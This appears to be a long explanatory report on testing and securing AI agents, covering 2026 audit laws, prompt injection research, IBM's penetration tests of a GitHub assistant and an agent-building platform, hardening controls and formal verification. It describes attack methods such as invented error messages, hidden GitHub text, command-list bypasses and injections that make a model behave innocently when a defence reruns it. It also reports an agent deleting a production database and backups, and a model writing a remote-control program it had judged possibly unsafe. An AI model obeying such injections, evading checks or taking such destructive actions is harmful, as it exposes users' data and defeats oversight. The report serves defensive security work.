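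Even on the best terms, independent testers cannot search everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a company of Anthropic's size and will miss whatever they have no time to read. Small teams can still find a lot in a narrow area. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR, which published the result itself, reports that the pair found several new vulnerabilities.

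### Can a paid tester be independent?

Some people object that testers can never be independent of a developer who pays them. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to accept a narrow scope and word its findings gently, even if nobody asks it to.

Accreditation partly answers this objection. A CHECK company that writes careless or flattering reports risks losing its place in the scheme, which may be worth more to it than any one customer. Publishing the scope also helps, because readers who know what the testers left out and which restrictions the customer imposed can discount the report accordingly, without guessing at anyone's motives. However, a developer can still choose the firm it expects to be the most lenient. Payment is therefore a reason to examine a report more closely, but it doesn't show that the report is worthless.

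An evaluator's independence may depend less on the size of its fee than on its other business with the company it tests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, so Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation fee by displeasing Anthropic. A firm that only does testing would have less to lose. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

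### The laws and pledges of 2026

Two US states passed laws on outside audits of AI in 2026. Illinois's SB 315 applies to large developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. From January 2028, they must hire a third party every year to conduct "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026) with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

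The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the enacted version, is more detailed. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the result.

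Since that definition depends on computing power, a model can qualify before its release. According to LegiScan's summary of the version that both chambers passed, *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must address risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The audit can therefore cover some unreleased systems. But it examines whether the company followed the rules, and an auditor could report full compliance without attacking any model.

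California's AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 to register with the state first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must not assess their own work, but reasonable pay for an audit does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. The law also requires the audit team to have the necessary skills, so independence alone is not enough. The audit report must list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access.

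The law covers only audits of controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. It makes no exception for prototypes, but it would not usually cover an ordinary penetration test of one. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed it together with SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. An analyst quoted by MLex (2026) described the Californian legislation as a first step towards later audit requirements.

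The companies' pledges cover more unfinished work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's assessors can receive source code and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and that Apollo will examine some unreleased models. Apollo's main question is whether models could secretly work against their developers, rather than whether a stranger could break in. The pledges are voluntary. So is the White House accord of September 2026, in which President Trump encouraged AI companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A small company that builds a support agent on somebody else's model would still have to find its own outside tester, because none of these measures would provide one.

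## Penetration tests of systems built on language models

Testers of the support agent have to attack a language model as well as ordinary software. In ordinary software, the same steps usually reproduce a flaw until somebody changes the code. Prompt injection is less predictable, which affects how testers have to work and how far readers can rely on their reports.

### What a language model changes

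Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a malicious ticket might fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. A report should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. The randomness also makes repairs harder to check. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so one failed rerun would have been weak evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problem. If an attack worked 5 per cent of the time before a repair, it must fail 59 times in a row afterwards before testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate has fallen.

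The attack is also ordinary text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that posed as a company policy about keeping records of calendar changes and got past a detector built to recognise injections. A detector strict enough to block that message would also block many real office notes.

A test result for one model may not apply to another. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, attacked seven models in the same 100 scenarios. Against one attacker, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 13 per cent of scenarios and its successor, 3.7 Flash, in 82 per cent. The next version, 3.8 Flash, resisted in 77 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance. A developer who switches suppliers could see a much larger drop. Against the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87 per cent of scenarios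 and Kimi K3, a capable model that anyone can download, in 5 per cent.

The same model can give different results if the developer changes how its input is formatted. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports testing a model trained to resist injection with the same 1,000 prompts in two formats. Attacks succeeded 32.0 per cent of the time when the whole prompt was presented as the user's own text, and 20.4 per cent when a label marked the malicious text as outside data. The developer of a prototype may rewrite the code that formats the input several times a month without thinking of it as a security change.

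### Testing the model and testing the software

A test of the model's behaviour measures how often the model obeys an attacker, and covers both the model and the instructions it operates under. In a test of the software, testers assume that the model has obeyed and examine the calling code, the tools and the host to find out what the attacker could then do. They can even leave the model out and send requests directly to the tools, which makes their results repeatable.

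The data layer needs both kinds of test. For the support agent, a software tester would check whether a stranger's ticket can end up in the notes the agent reads while helping somebody else, and a model tester would check how often the agent obeys an instruction planted in those notes.

People can easily mistake a test of one kind for the other. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models, so their figures describe the models and not the products that customers use. Conversely, a team that tests the support agent's web form and server may never find out how the model responds to a hostile ticket.

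*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences with more than 20,000 attacks. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model and revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

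That result is encouraging, but it covers only the route that the filter guards. If the support agent had a filter on its replies, a stranger might still get the agent to run a command in the container that sends a customer's record to an outside server, bypassing the filter. A software test would check for that route, and the developer could close it by cutting off the container's network access, whichever model the agent used.

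### IBM's test of a GitHub assistant

The GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested in 2025 had flaws of both kinds. A repository's owner starts the assistant by attaching a special tag to a bug report. One or more agents read the report, its comments and a copy of the code, then suggest where the bug is. A judging step picks one suggestion and posts it as a comment. If the owner has enabled editing, additional agents write a fix for the owner to review.

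IBM's testers had the source code and a diagram of the infrastructure, and they tested a separate copy of the assistant to avoid disrupting the live service. They assumed that a real attacker, whether a contributor or an owner, would see only the assistant's comments, proposed changes and other visible effects. The testers said their inside access only saved time, because a determined attacker could have learned similar things by using the assistant.

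The testers found that a contributor could corrupt the assistant's proposed repairs. The assistant compared the error messages in a bug report with the code, but when the two disagreed, it often treated the report as correct. An attacker could describe an error that didn't exist and instruct the assistant to edit its own copy of the code to match. The original repository didn't change, but the assistant based its proposed repair on the altered copy.

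Both kinds of attacker could also run their own programs on the host. From there, the testers connected to an outside server and found that the container could still reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories. Somebody who could only file a bug report on one project might therefore have obtained private data from another.

The assistant's developers had relied partly on the owner's approval. They told the testers that an owner who tagged a bug report was consenting to anything the assistant did as a result. But GitHub's formatting lets people include text that doesn't appear on the page. The assistant read the raw version, so an owner could approve instructions without seeing them.

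The developers had also restricted the assistant to a list of allowed commands, chosen from those it often used in benchmark tests. Some of these commands have little-known features that can start other programs. The code that enforced the list also skipped the check for banned commands once it recognised an allowed one, so an attacker could attach a banned command to an allowed one. Monitoring didn't catch the attacks either, because the assistant's actions came from a trusted internal service and looked legitimate.

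The paper doesn't report how often the injections worked, and an invented error might not work as well on a newer model. But changing the model wouldn't remove the container's access to other people's repositories. As long as that access remains, an attacker needs only one successful injection to use it.

### What zero successes show

Suppose a tester sends the support agent 3,000 malicious tickets and none of them works. If each ticket has the same probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^3000. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

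p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the limit, here about 0.1 per cent per attempt. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent.

A success rate of 0.1 per cent is still a substantial risk because an attacker can easily make many attempts. An attacker who sends 1,000 tickets would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. To show with the same confidence that an attacker sending 1,000 tickets has at most a 5 per cent chance of success, the tester would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

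Even these limits hold only if the tester's 3,000 tickets are a random sample of all the tickets that the agent will face. Attackers' tickets may not resemble them, because attackers choose what to write and drop approaches that fail. If the tester produced all 3,000 tickets from six templates, the test may also be closer to six trials than to 3,000.

Kurakin and colleagues give figures showing that the limit fails. In each of their scenarios, a model uses tools to carry out a user's request, and the attacker controls part of what the last tool returns. The attacker wins if the model then makes a particular unrelated tool call with almost exactly the right details. In one scenario, the attacker must trick a model that is booking a tutoring session into recording somebody's blood pressure.

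The attacker is a group of sixteen AI agents in eight teams. The agents write injections, see how the target responds, share notes and look up the best attempts so far. The researchers ran the attack with different models controlling the agents. With each of three weaker Gemini models, the group made up to 150 attempts in each of the 100 scenarios and never got Gemini 4 Argon to make the unwanted call.

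For each weaker model, that is up to 15,000 attempts without a success, which gives an upper limit of about 0.02 per cent per attempt. Another 150 attempts should then succeed in at most 3 per cent of scenarios. But when Argon itself controlled the attacking agents, they succeeded in 13 per cent of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 per cent within 320. (A separate analysis in the paper puts one of the weaker models at about 1 per cent instead of zero, which makes little difference to the comparison.)

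Argon was better at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's task. Access to the target's previously hidden reasoning also helped one of the weaker models, raising its success rate from zero to 8 per cent.

The researchers chose harmless actions so that they could measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source separately from whether it recognises danger. These percentages therefore aren't rates of real break-ins. A model that can be tricked into recording somebody's blood pressure might still refuse to send money to a stranger.

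### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already shown the same weakness in published defences. Their paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading academic conference. They chose twelve defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but those results came from fixed collections of attacks or from general-purpose automated attacks not adapted to the particular defence.

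The researchers used four kinds of adaptive attack. The first calculated which changes to the text would push the model towards the answer the attacker wanted. The second trained a language model to attack by rewarding its successes, and the third searched for injections by trial and error. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed to find attacks for $20,000 in prizes.

The search attack starts with a pool of candidate injections. A language model reads some of the earlier attempts, along with feedback on how the target responded, and writes eight new versions. The attack tries each one on the target, and a second model scores it from 1 to 10 according to how close it came. The search keeps the best and most varied candidates and repeats the process, up to 800 attempts per scenario. Some of its results on AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks for agents, were as follows:

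| Defence | Model | Success of fixed attacks | Success of search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks out the untrusted text) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% |
| PIGuard (a separate detector) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |
| Meta-SecAlign (training against injection) | Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% |

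The zeros in the third column would look excellent in a penetration test report. Where the search succeeded, it usually needed few attempts, with medians from 14 to 58 for the combinations in the table.

Knowing about a defence also helped the attacker. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injection. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios without any knowledge of the defence. Given details of the defence, the search found injections that instructed the model to behave innocently during the second run, and its success rate rose to 95 per cent.

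Together, the human competitors succeeded in every scenario they were given. In the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, the search succeeded in 69 per cent and the best individual competitor in 75 per cent. The comparison favours the group, because many people worked on each scenario while the search had a single run. Even so, a creative person may be able to break a system that an automated test could not.

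Some defences also made the agent less useful. With PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 74 per cent. Testers should report how much legitimate work the agent still does, because an agent that refuses every task would get the best score on a test that counts only successful attacks.

The study may have been too harsh, because the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and deliberately ignored cost. Other work has found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the most successful fixed attack worked 21.7 per cent of the time and the most successful adaptive one 41.8 per cent. The size of the gap evidently depends on the model and the attacker, but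 adaptive attacks consistently do better. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, also found that an adaptive attack did much better than fixed ones against nearly all of them.

Nasr and colleagues didn't test systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text, because their attack was certain to fail against such systems in most scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls for strong adaptive tests of these designs too.

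### The defenders' reply

A later revision of *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) accepts the result and acknowledges that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

Some of the same researchers then built a stronger defence, described in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They identify two faults in the earlier training. It used only simple, fixed injections, and it penalised the model for straying too far from the undefended original, even on inputs where the original would have obeyed the attacker. The new method searches for a strong injection for each training example, with up to 240 attempts, then trains the model to respond as the original would have without the injection.

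The team tested the new defence with the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*. Chawin Sitawarin, who had built that attack, also co-wrote the new paper. The test used Qwen3.6-27B and allowed the attack 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo tasks. The attack succeeded on 78.8 per cent of tasks against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8 per cent against the new defence. The model with the new defence completed ordinary tasks about as well as the undefended model.

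Chen and colleagues argue that this weakens the common view that developers cannot rely on a model to be secure. Their argument has some merit, because a ninefold reduction in a serious attacker's success rate is a real improvement, and sandboxes fail too. But the attacks still succeeded on seven of 80 tasks (8.8 per cent), although none of AgentDojo's fixed attacks had worked against the new defence. A successful attack on the new model cost $34.90 on average, which someone trying to steal customer records could easily afford. The researchers don't consider prompt injection solved.

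Their paper also shows why one adaptive test isn't enough. In August 2026, *SecOPD* (2026) introduced another way to train models against injection. An attacker trained specifically to beat the resulting model succeeded on 9.0 per cent of examples, in what the paper called the strongest adaptive setting. Two months later, Chen and colleagues trained a model with the same method and data, and attacked it with the search method. The search succeeded on 86.7 per cent of examples, with up to 800 attempts at each, compared with the trained attacker's ten.

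## What production hardening shows

Even the best of the trained defences above let some adaptive attacks through, so a careful developer also limits what an attacker gains when an attack succeeds. Much of that work is production hardening, in which the developer removes unneeded functions, privileges, network access and exposed secrets, and adds monitoring and ways to recover. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance from security specialists at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and SANS, who hold that the model is never the security control and put the controls in the software around it.

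### The parts of hardening

An attacker who takes over an agent can use everything the agent can access. If the support agent needs four commands to diagnose faults, its container should not hold a compiler and a download tool as well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and to include only components whose effects the owner fully understands. Developers who install a ready-made bundle of tools to get a prototype working quickly rarely meet that standard.

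Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. It limits the harm from accidents as well as attacks. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a software company, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

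The right amount of access also depends on who the agent is working for. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes agents that held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. The AWS and SANS specialists recommend applying the user's own permissions when the agent fetches data, before anything reaches the model. They also warn against letting a single component access sensitive data, communicate with outsiders and read untrusted text. The support agent can do all three. Its developer could split it into one component that reads the stranger's ticket and chooses a category from a fixed list, and another that fetches the customer's record without receiving the ticket's text.

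Isolation limits the damage from code that an agent runs. Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all this code as untrusted and running it under an account with few rights, with the operating system restricting which files and system functions it can use. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises joint practices from US agencies, dated October 2026 and meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies also recommend using each machine only once where possible, so that an intruder's files don't survive into the next task.

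Limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to send out stolen data or control the container from outside. The usual setup blocks every destination except those on a short list and sends the permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. An attacker could still use the permitted routes, which must include the one the support agent uses to send replies.

Passwords and access keys need separate treatment because a thief can use them without the agent. NVIDIA's testers often collected credentials from agents and used them elsewhere. A developer can keep credentials in a dedicated store that the agent cannot read, and can replace permanent ones with ones that expire when the task ends.

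Patching removes flaws that somebody has already found. Eykholt and colleagues illustrate its limits with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps. One OpenClaw bug let an attacker run commands after a single click, and a patch can fix that kind of bug. But OpenClaw also normally runs with all its user's permissions and can change its own code and settings, so a successful prompt injection could in theory switch off its defences. This weakness comes from the assistant's power to act as its user, which is why people install it.

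Logs and alerts can shorten an attack and help people find out what happened, but they don't prevent one. The agent should not be able to alter its own logs. The AWS and SANS specialists advise collecting at least 30 days of normal behaviour before tuning the alerts, since detection systems built for human users misjudge agents. A prototype whose tools change every week will not produce 30 days of consistent behaviour.

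Rate limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. If each ticket has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, limiting the attacker to 20 tickets instead of 1,000 cuts the chance of at least one success from 63 per cent to 2 per cent. The benefit disappears if the attacker can open another fifty accounts.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier version that worked. It depends on backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach, which PocketOS evidently lacked. Restoring a database won't retrieve a record that the agent has already sent to a stranger, so a developer also needs an incident response plan, which sets out who stops the agent and how. Switching off one machine may not stop the agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop worried that agents could still act through connected services, and called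 for more attention to revoking the agents' credentials.

### Evidence for hardening

Because hardening is work and not evidence, a developer who claims to have done it should be able to show a record that particular controls are present and enforced. One way to produce that record is to compare the system's settings with a baseline, a list of the settings it ought to have. Another is to attempt what each control forbids. For the support agent, the two might look like this:

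| Control | Configuration check | Test of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic | The firewall lists only approved destinations | A command in the container tries to reach another server and fails |
| Least privilege | The lookup tool's database account can only read | The tool asks for another customer's record and gets a refusal |
| Secrets | No password appears in the container's settings | A tester with full command access searches the container and finds none |
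| Logging | Logs go to a separate server | The agent tries to delete an entry and fails |
| Rate limit | The limit is 20 tickets a day | The system rejects the 21st ticket |
| Rollback | Yesterday's backup exists | Somebody restores it to an empty machine |

A configuration check takes less work but is easier to pass. Eykholt and colleagues tested a GitHub assistant that had a list of permitted commands. A check would have confirmed that the list existed, but the testers got around it. OpenClaw can run tools in a container, but its main session runs outside one by default, so the existence of this feature is weak evidence of how a particular installation runs its tools. OpenClaw's permission rules also apply at several levels, and their order of precedence is complicated. Eykholt and colleagues point out that an audit can miss an error when the written rules are valid but don't express what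 the user intended.

According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, AI developers disclosed in 2026 that some test environments they had thought isolated were misconfigured. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to expect highly capable agents to find such mistakes frequently. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also recommend attacking controls before relying on them, and confirming that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident.

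Passing every check doesn't show that the baseline is sufficient. NIST is preparing control sets, called overlays, for particular kinds of AI system. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay results from tailoring a general baseline to a use. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as planned, but offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI. In the meantime, developers can use other lists, such as the companion guides for language models and agents announced in the Center for Internet Security's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities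 in October and concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them.

The support agent could pass every check in the table and still leak a customer's record through a note planted in its memory, because none of the six controls covers what the agent may remember. Blocking outside servers wouldn't help if the note contained an instruction to put the record in the agent's next reply to the stranger, since the agent is allowed to send replies.

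The record also doesn't show that the code is free of flaws. Suppose the lookup tool has a bug and compares only the first six digits of an account number. It would still refuse most requests for other customers' records, probably including the one the tester tried. Finding the bug would take a code review, a test that happened to use an account number with the same first six digits, or formal verification of the tool.

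### IBM's test of an agent-building platform

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues tested an agent-building platform whose makers had left most of its hardening to users. The platform had begun as a place to try out chat models, and its makers then added a library of tools so that users could build agents and publish them at a public web address.

The testers concentrated on two tools that could run code, a Python interpreter and a builder for custom tools. They asked an agent to write a program that would give them remote control of the container. The model identified the program as possibly unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. With the tool builder, users could bypass the model entirely by running their own Python code from a debugging screen.

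There may be good reasons to let users run code on a platform for building agents, so the harm depends largely on what that code can reach. Besides the open outgoing traffic, internal addresses and persistent data mentioned earlier, the testers found that the container had little filtering of system functions, could reach sensitive resources on its host, and contained leftover security certificates. Eykholt and colleagues describe these as openings for further attacks but don't report taking over other machines.

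Leaving the safeguards to users was unrealistic because they could not have fixed most of these problems. Someone designing a chatbot on a platform can write careful instructions and choose fewer tools, but the platform's owner normally controls the container's network rules and storage.

After the tests, the researchers asked the development teams what protection they had put in place beforehand. One answer was that the existing cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had already hosted other applications and included monitoring for unusual behaviour. Eykholt and colleagues reply that ordinary applications offer a fixed set of functions, whereas an agent writes and runs new code in response to outside text. Controls that are adequate for an ordinary application can therefore be inadequate for an agent on the same servers. A developer who cites a cloud provider's security needs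 to show that it covers what the agent does.

These faults seem to be common. NVIDIA's red team assessed agents for six months and usually found the same four problems in the ones it could exploit: missing access control, tools that ran arbitrary code, no limits on outgoing traffic, and secrets in plain text. NVIDIA recommends its own sandbox as one of the remedies, but its list of problems closely matches what IBM's testers found.

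### OpenClaw and a hardened fork

In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, Metere (2026) tried to measure the effect of hardening by comparing OpenClaw with enclawed-oss, a fork of OpenClaw (a modified copy that is developed separately). Metere created the fork and also tested a proprietary version of it, and therefore has an interest in the result.

The fork keeps a tamper-evident log and compares it with the changes an agent has actually made. It checks for four kinds of mismatch: an action without a log entry, an entry without an action, a failed action that left changes behind, and an action on the wrong target. Metere prepared 100 legitimate and 100 malicious samples for each kind of mismatch on each of two messaging services, Discord and Telegram, for a total of 1,600. OpenClaw caught none of the 800 malicious samples, while the fork caught all of them and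 blocked none of the legitimate ones.

The test's design almost guaranteed the fork's perfect score and OpenClaw's zero. Metere generated the malicious messages from the same patterns that the fork's detectors look for, and acknowledges that this measures coverage of those patterns, not performance on new attacks. OpenClaw processed each sample with its command for sending messages, which has no content filter and so could not have blocked anything. The command ran in a trial mode that stops before sending, and the test left out the loop in which OpenClaw's model decides what to do.

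Most of the samples also didn't create the mismatches they were supposed to represent. A "wrong target" attack, for example, was a message containing an email address and a phone number, which the fork's personal-data filter recognised. Only the samples for forged log entries made the log differ from the agent's actions.

Metere then had ten language models write the messages, to test whether the fork could handle attacks it wasn't designed for. In each category, four to six models produced enough usable attacks to score, and the fork again caught 100 per cent of them. But a message counted as an attack only if the fork blocked it or it matched a list containing all the fork's own patterns and some looser ones, so the score excluded attacks of an unfamiliar form. When Metere added five patterns to the filter for secrets and repeated the test with four models, the fork blocked 14.6 per cent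 more messages. The gap that the new patterns filled had not affected the score, which was 100 per cent both before and after the change.

In a larger run, with its untuned monitor for unusual activity switched on, the proprietary version blocked 37,787 of 40,000 legitimate samples. The test sent about 250 samples a second, and the monitor treats 60 requests a minute from one source as suspicious. Metere expects no such false alarms at normal speeds, which is plausible, but this run didn't test it.

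The paper's more useful evidence is an inventory. Metere searched OpenClaw's 14,419 source files and its documentation for seven security mechanisms, including a tamper-evident log and a way to verify signed extensions, and found none. An operator who needs those mechanisms knows to look elsewhere. But calling OpenClaw "unhardened" overstates the problem, because Eykholt and colleagues found that it had several layers of permission lists, containers for its tools, and malware scans of add-ons. They also found that it had had some formal models, which its developers had since withdrawn.

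Neither result would help the support agent's developer much. Metere excludes attacks that only read data, because they change nothing and so leave no mismatch to detect. The attack that the developer promises to prevent, reading another customer's record, is of this kind.

### Does hardening a prototype waste effort?

Some security controls aren't worth adding to a prototype, because most of its code won't survive. For example, it isn't worth spending a week tuning alerts for a tool that may be gone by the end of the month.

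But the timing should depend on what the prototype can reach. An agent with invented records, no network connection and no real credentials can do little harm even if an attacker controls it completely. That changes the first time it handles real data or connects to a network. A reasonable division would be:

| Part of hardening | Before the first run with real data or network access | Once the design settles |
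|---|---|---|
| Functions | Remove tools the experiment doesn't use | Build a minimal container |
| Privileges | Use an account limited to the records needed | Write detailed rules for each role |
| Isolation | Run code in a disposable container with few rights | Refine the filters on system functions |
| Outgoing traffic | Block all but named destinations | Automate reviews of the list |
| Secrets | Use short-lived credentials the agent cannot read | Automate their replacement |
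| Patching | Install current versions | Set a maintenance schedule |
| Logs and alerts | Keep full logs out of the agent's reach | Tune alerts to normal behaviour |
| Rate limits | Set a low fixed cap | Adjust the cap to real demand |
| Recovery | Test a backup and a way to stop the agent and revoke its access | Hold regular drills |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for somewhat more. Their prerequisites for organisations adopting agents include isolation, least privilege, rate limits and expiring credentials, as well as threat modelling and incident response plans that staff test regularly. A small team experimenting with a few real records could start with a one-page plan, provided that someone has tested the off switch.

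Most of the work in the middle column also carries over when the developer rewrites the agent, because network rules, database accounts and backups lie outside the agent's code. Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call, which would reduce the work further. The developer has to repeat the tests after each change, but a script can try a forbidden connection or submit a 21st ticket in a few seconds.

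## What a formal proof covers

Formal verification could rule out the six-digit bug in the lookup tool for every account number, including those no tester would think to try. The developer writes a specification and a proof that the program meets it, and software called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

### From specification to checked proof

Suppose account numbers have eight digits. The lookup tool receives c, the logged-in customer's number, and n, the number that the agent asks for. Its specification could be:

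for all c, n and r: if lookup(c, n) returns record r, then account(r) = c

In words, every record the tool returns belongs to the logged-in customer. There are 10^16 pairs of c and n, so a computer running a million tests a second would need more than 300 years to try them all. A proof needs only two cases. If n equals c, the tool fetches record n, which belongs to the customer. If n differs from c, the tool refuses. Every pair falls under one of these cases, so this short argument covers every input. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) draws the same contrast between tests, which check a specification on finitely many inputs, and proofs, which check it on all of them.

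If the tool compared only the first six digits, it would treat the different numbers 12345678 and 12345699 as equal. The second case would then fail, so nobody could complete the proof.

People or AI systems write formal proofs in languages such as Lean and Isabelle/HOL. A proof checker's core is a small program that tests each step against a few logical rules, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. They still have to trust the core, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's core in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

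A checked proof can still have gaps. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) notes that most provers let an author mark a statement as true and prove it later. A developer who cites a proof should confirm that no such placeholders remain. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run their own tests on AI-generated Lean code before relying on it.

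### A sound proof of the wrong property

Suppose an agent may read only the files inside a directory called /repo. Its developer writes a guard that accepts a file path if the path begins with "/repo/", and proves this specification:

for every path p: if the guard accepts p, then p begins with "/repo/"

An attacker then gets the agent to ask for "/repo/../secrets". The guard accepts this path because it begins with the right characters. But ".." means "go up one directory", so the operating system opens /secrets, which is outside /repo. The proof is correct, but the specification describes only the text of the path, while the developer cared about which file the system would open.

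A better specification would require that whenever the guard accepts p, the file that p leads to is inside /repo. The original guard doesn't meet this specification because it accepts "/repo/../secrets", which leads outside /repo. To prove that a new guard meets it, the developer has to define mathematically how the operating system follows a path, including links that redirect it elsewhere. The developer must also assume or prove that nobody can change a link between the guard's check and the opening of the file.

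A guard that refused every path would satisfy both specifications, so the developer also needs to specify which paths the guard must accept.

### A search that stops too early

In model checking, a program searches a simplified mathematical description of a system, called a formal model, for a state that breaks a stated property. Heiser (2021), in *Verification and seL4*, lists automation as model checking's main advantage and rapid growth in the number of states as a drawback.

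Suppose the support agent's calling code numbers its sessions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stores the customer record for session i in slot i mod 2 (the remainder after dividing i by 2). The developer wants to show that no two sessions share a slot. Each session can be waiting, open, holding a record or closed, so two sessions have 4² = 16 combinations of stages. A model checker tries all 16 and finds no violation, because session 1 always uses slot 1 and session 2 always uses slot 0.

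Session 3 also uses slot 1. If it loads its record before session 1 replies, the first customer receives the third customer's data. A search bounded at two sessions cannot find this fault because the fault requires a third.

Raising the bound to three sessions would reveal this fault, but another fault might appear only with four sessions, or with many more. With ten sessions there are about a million combinations of stages, and with twenty more than a trillion. Model checkers can skip some of the repetition, but this growth still limits how many sessions they can check.

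A proof for any number of sessions would have to show that different sessions always have different remainders. Sessions 1 and 3 have the same remainder, so attempting the proof would expose the fault. Some tools combine the two methods. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes Veil, which produces either an example of a failing run or a full proof. Veil's users have proved properties of a protocol for any number of computers.

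The bounded search would be enough if the real system could never have a third session. In that case, the developer should state the two-session limit as a condition of the claim and make sure the code enforces it.

### Four levels of verification

Developers use "formally verified" for results that reach very different distances towards the running program:

| What the developer has done | What it establishes | What the reader must still trust |
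|---|---|---|
| Searched a formal model up to a bound | No state within the bound breaks the property | Larger cases, and the match between model and code |
| Proved a property of a formal model | Every state of the model has the property | The match between model and code |
| Proved a property of the source code | Every run of that code has the property, if the compiler and hardware work correctly | The compiler, the libraries and the hardware |
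| Proved a property of the machine code | The instructions that the processor runs have the property | The hardware and its mathematical description |

At every level the reader also has to trust the specification and the tool that checked the result.

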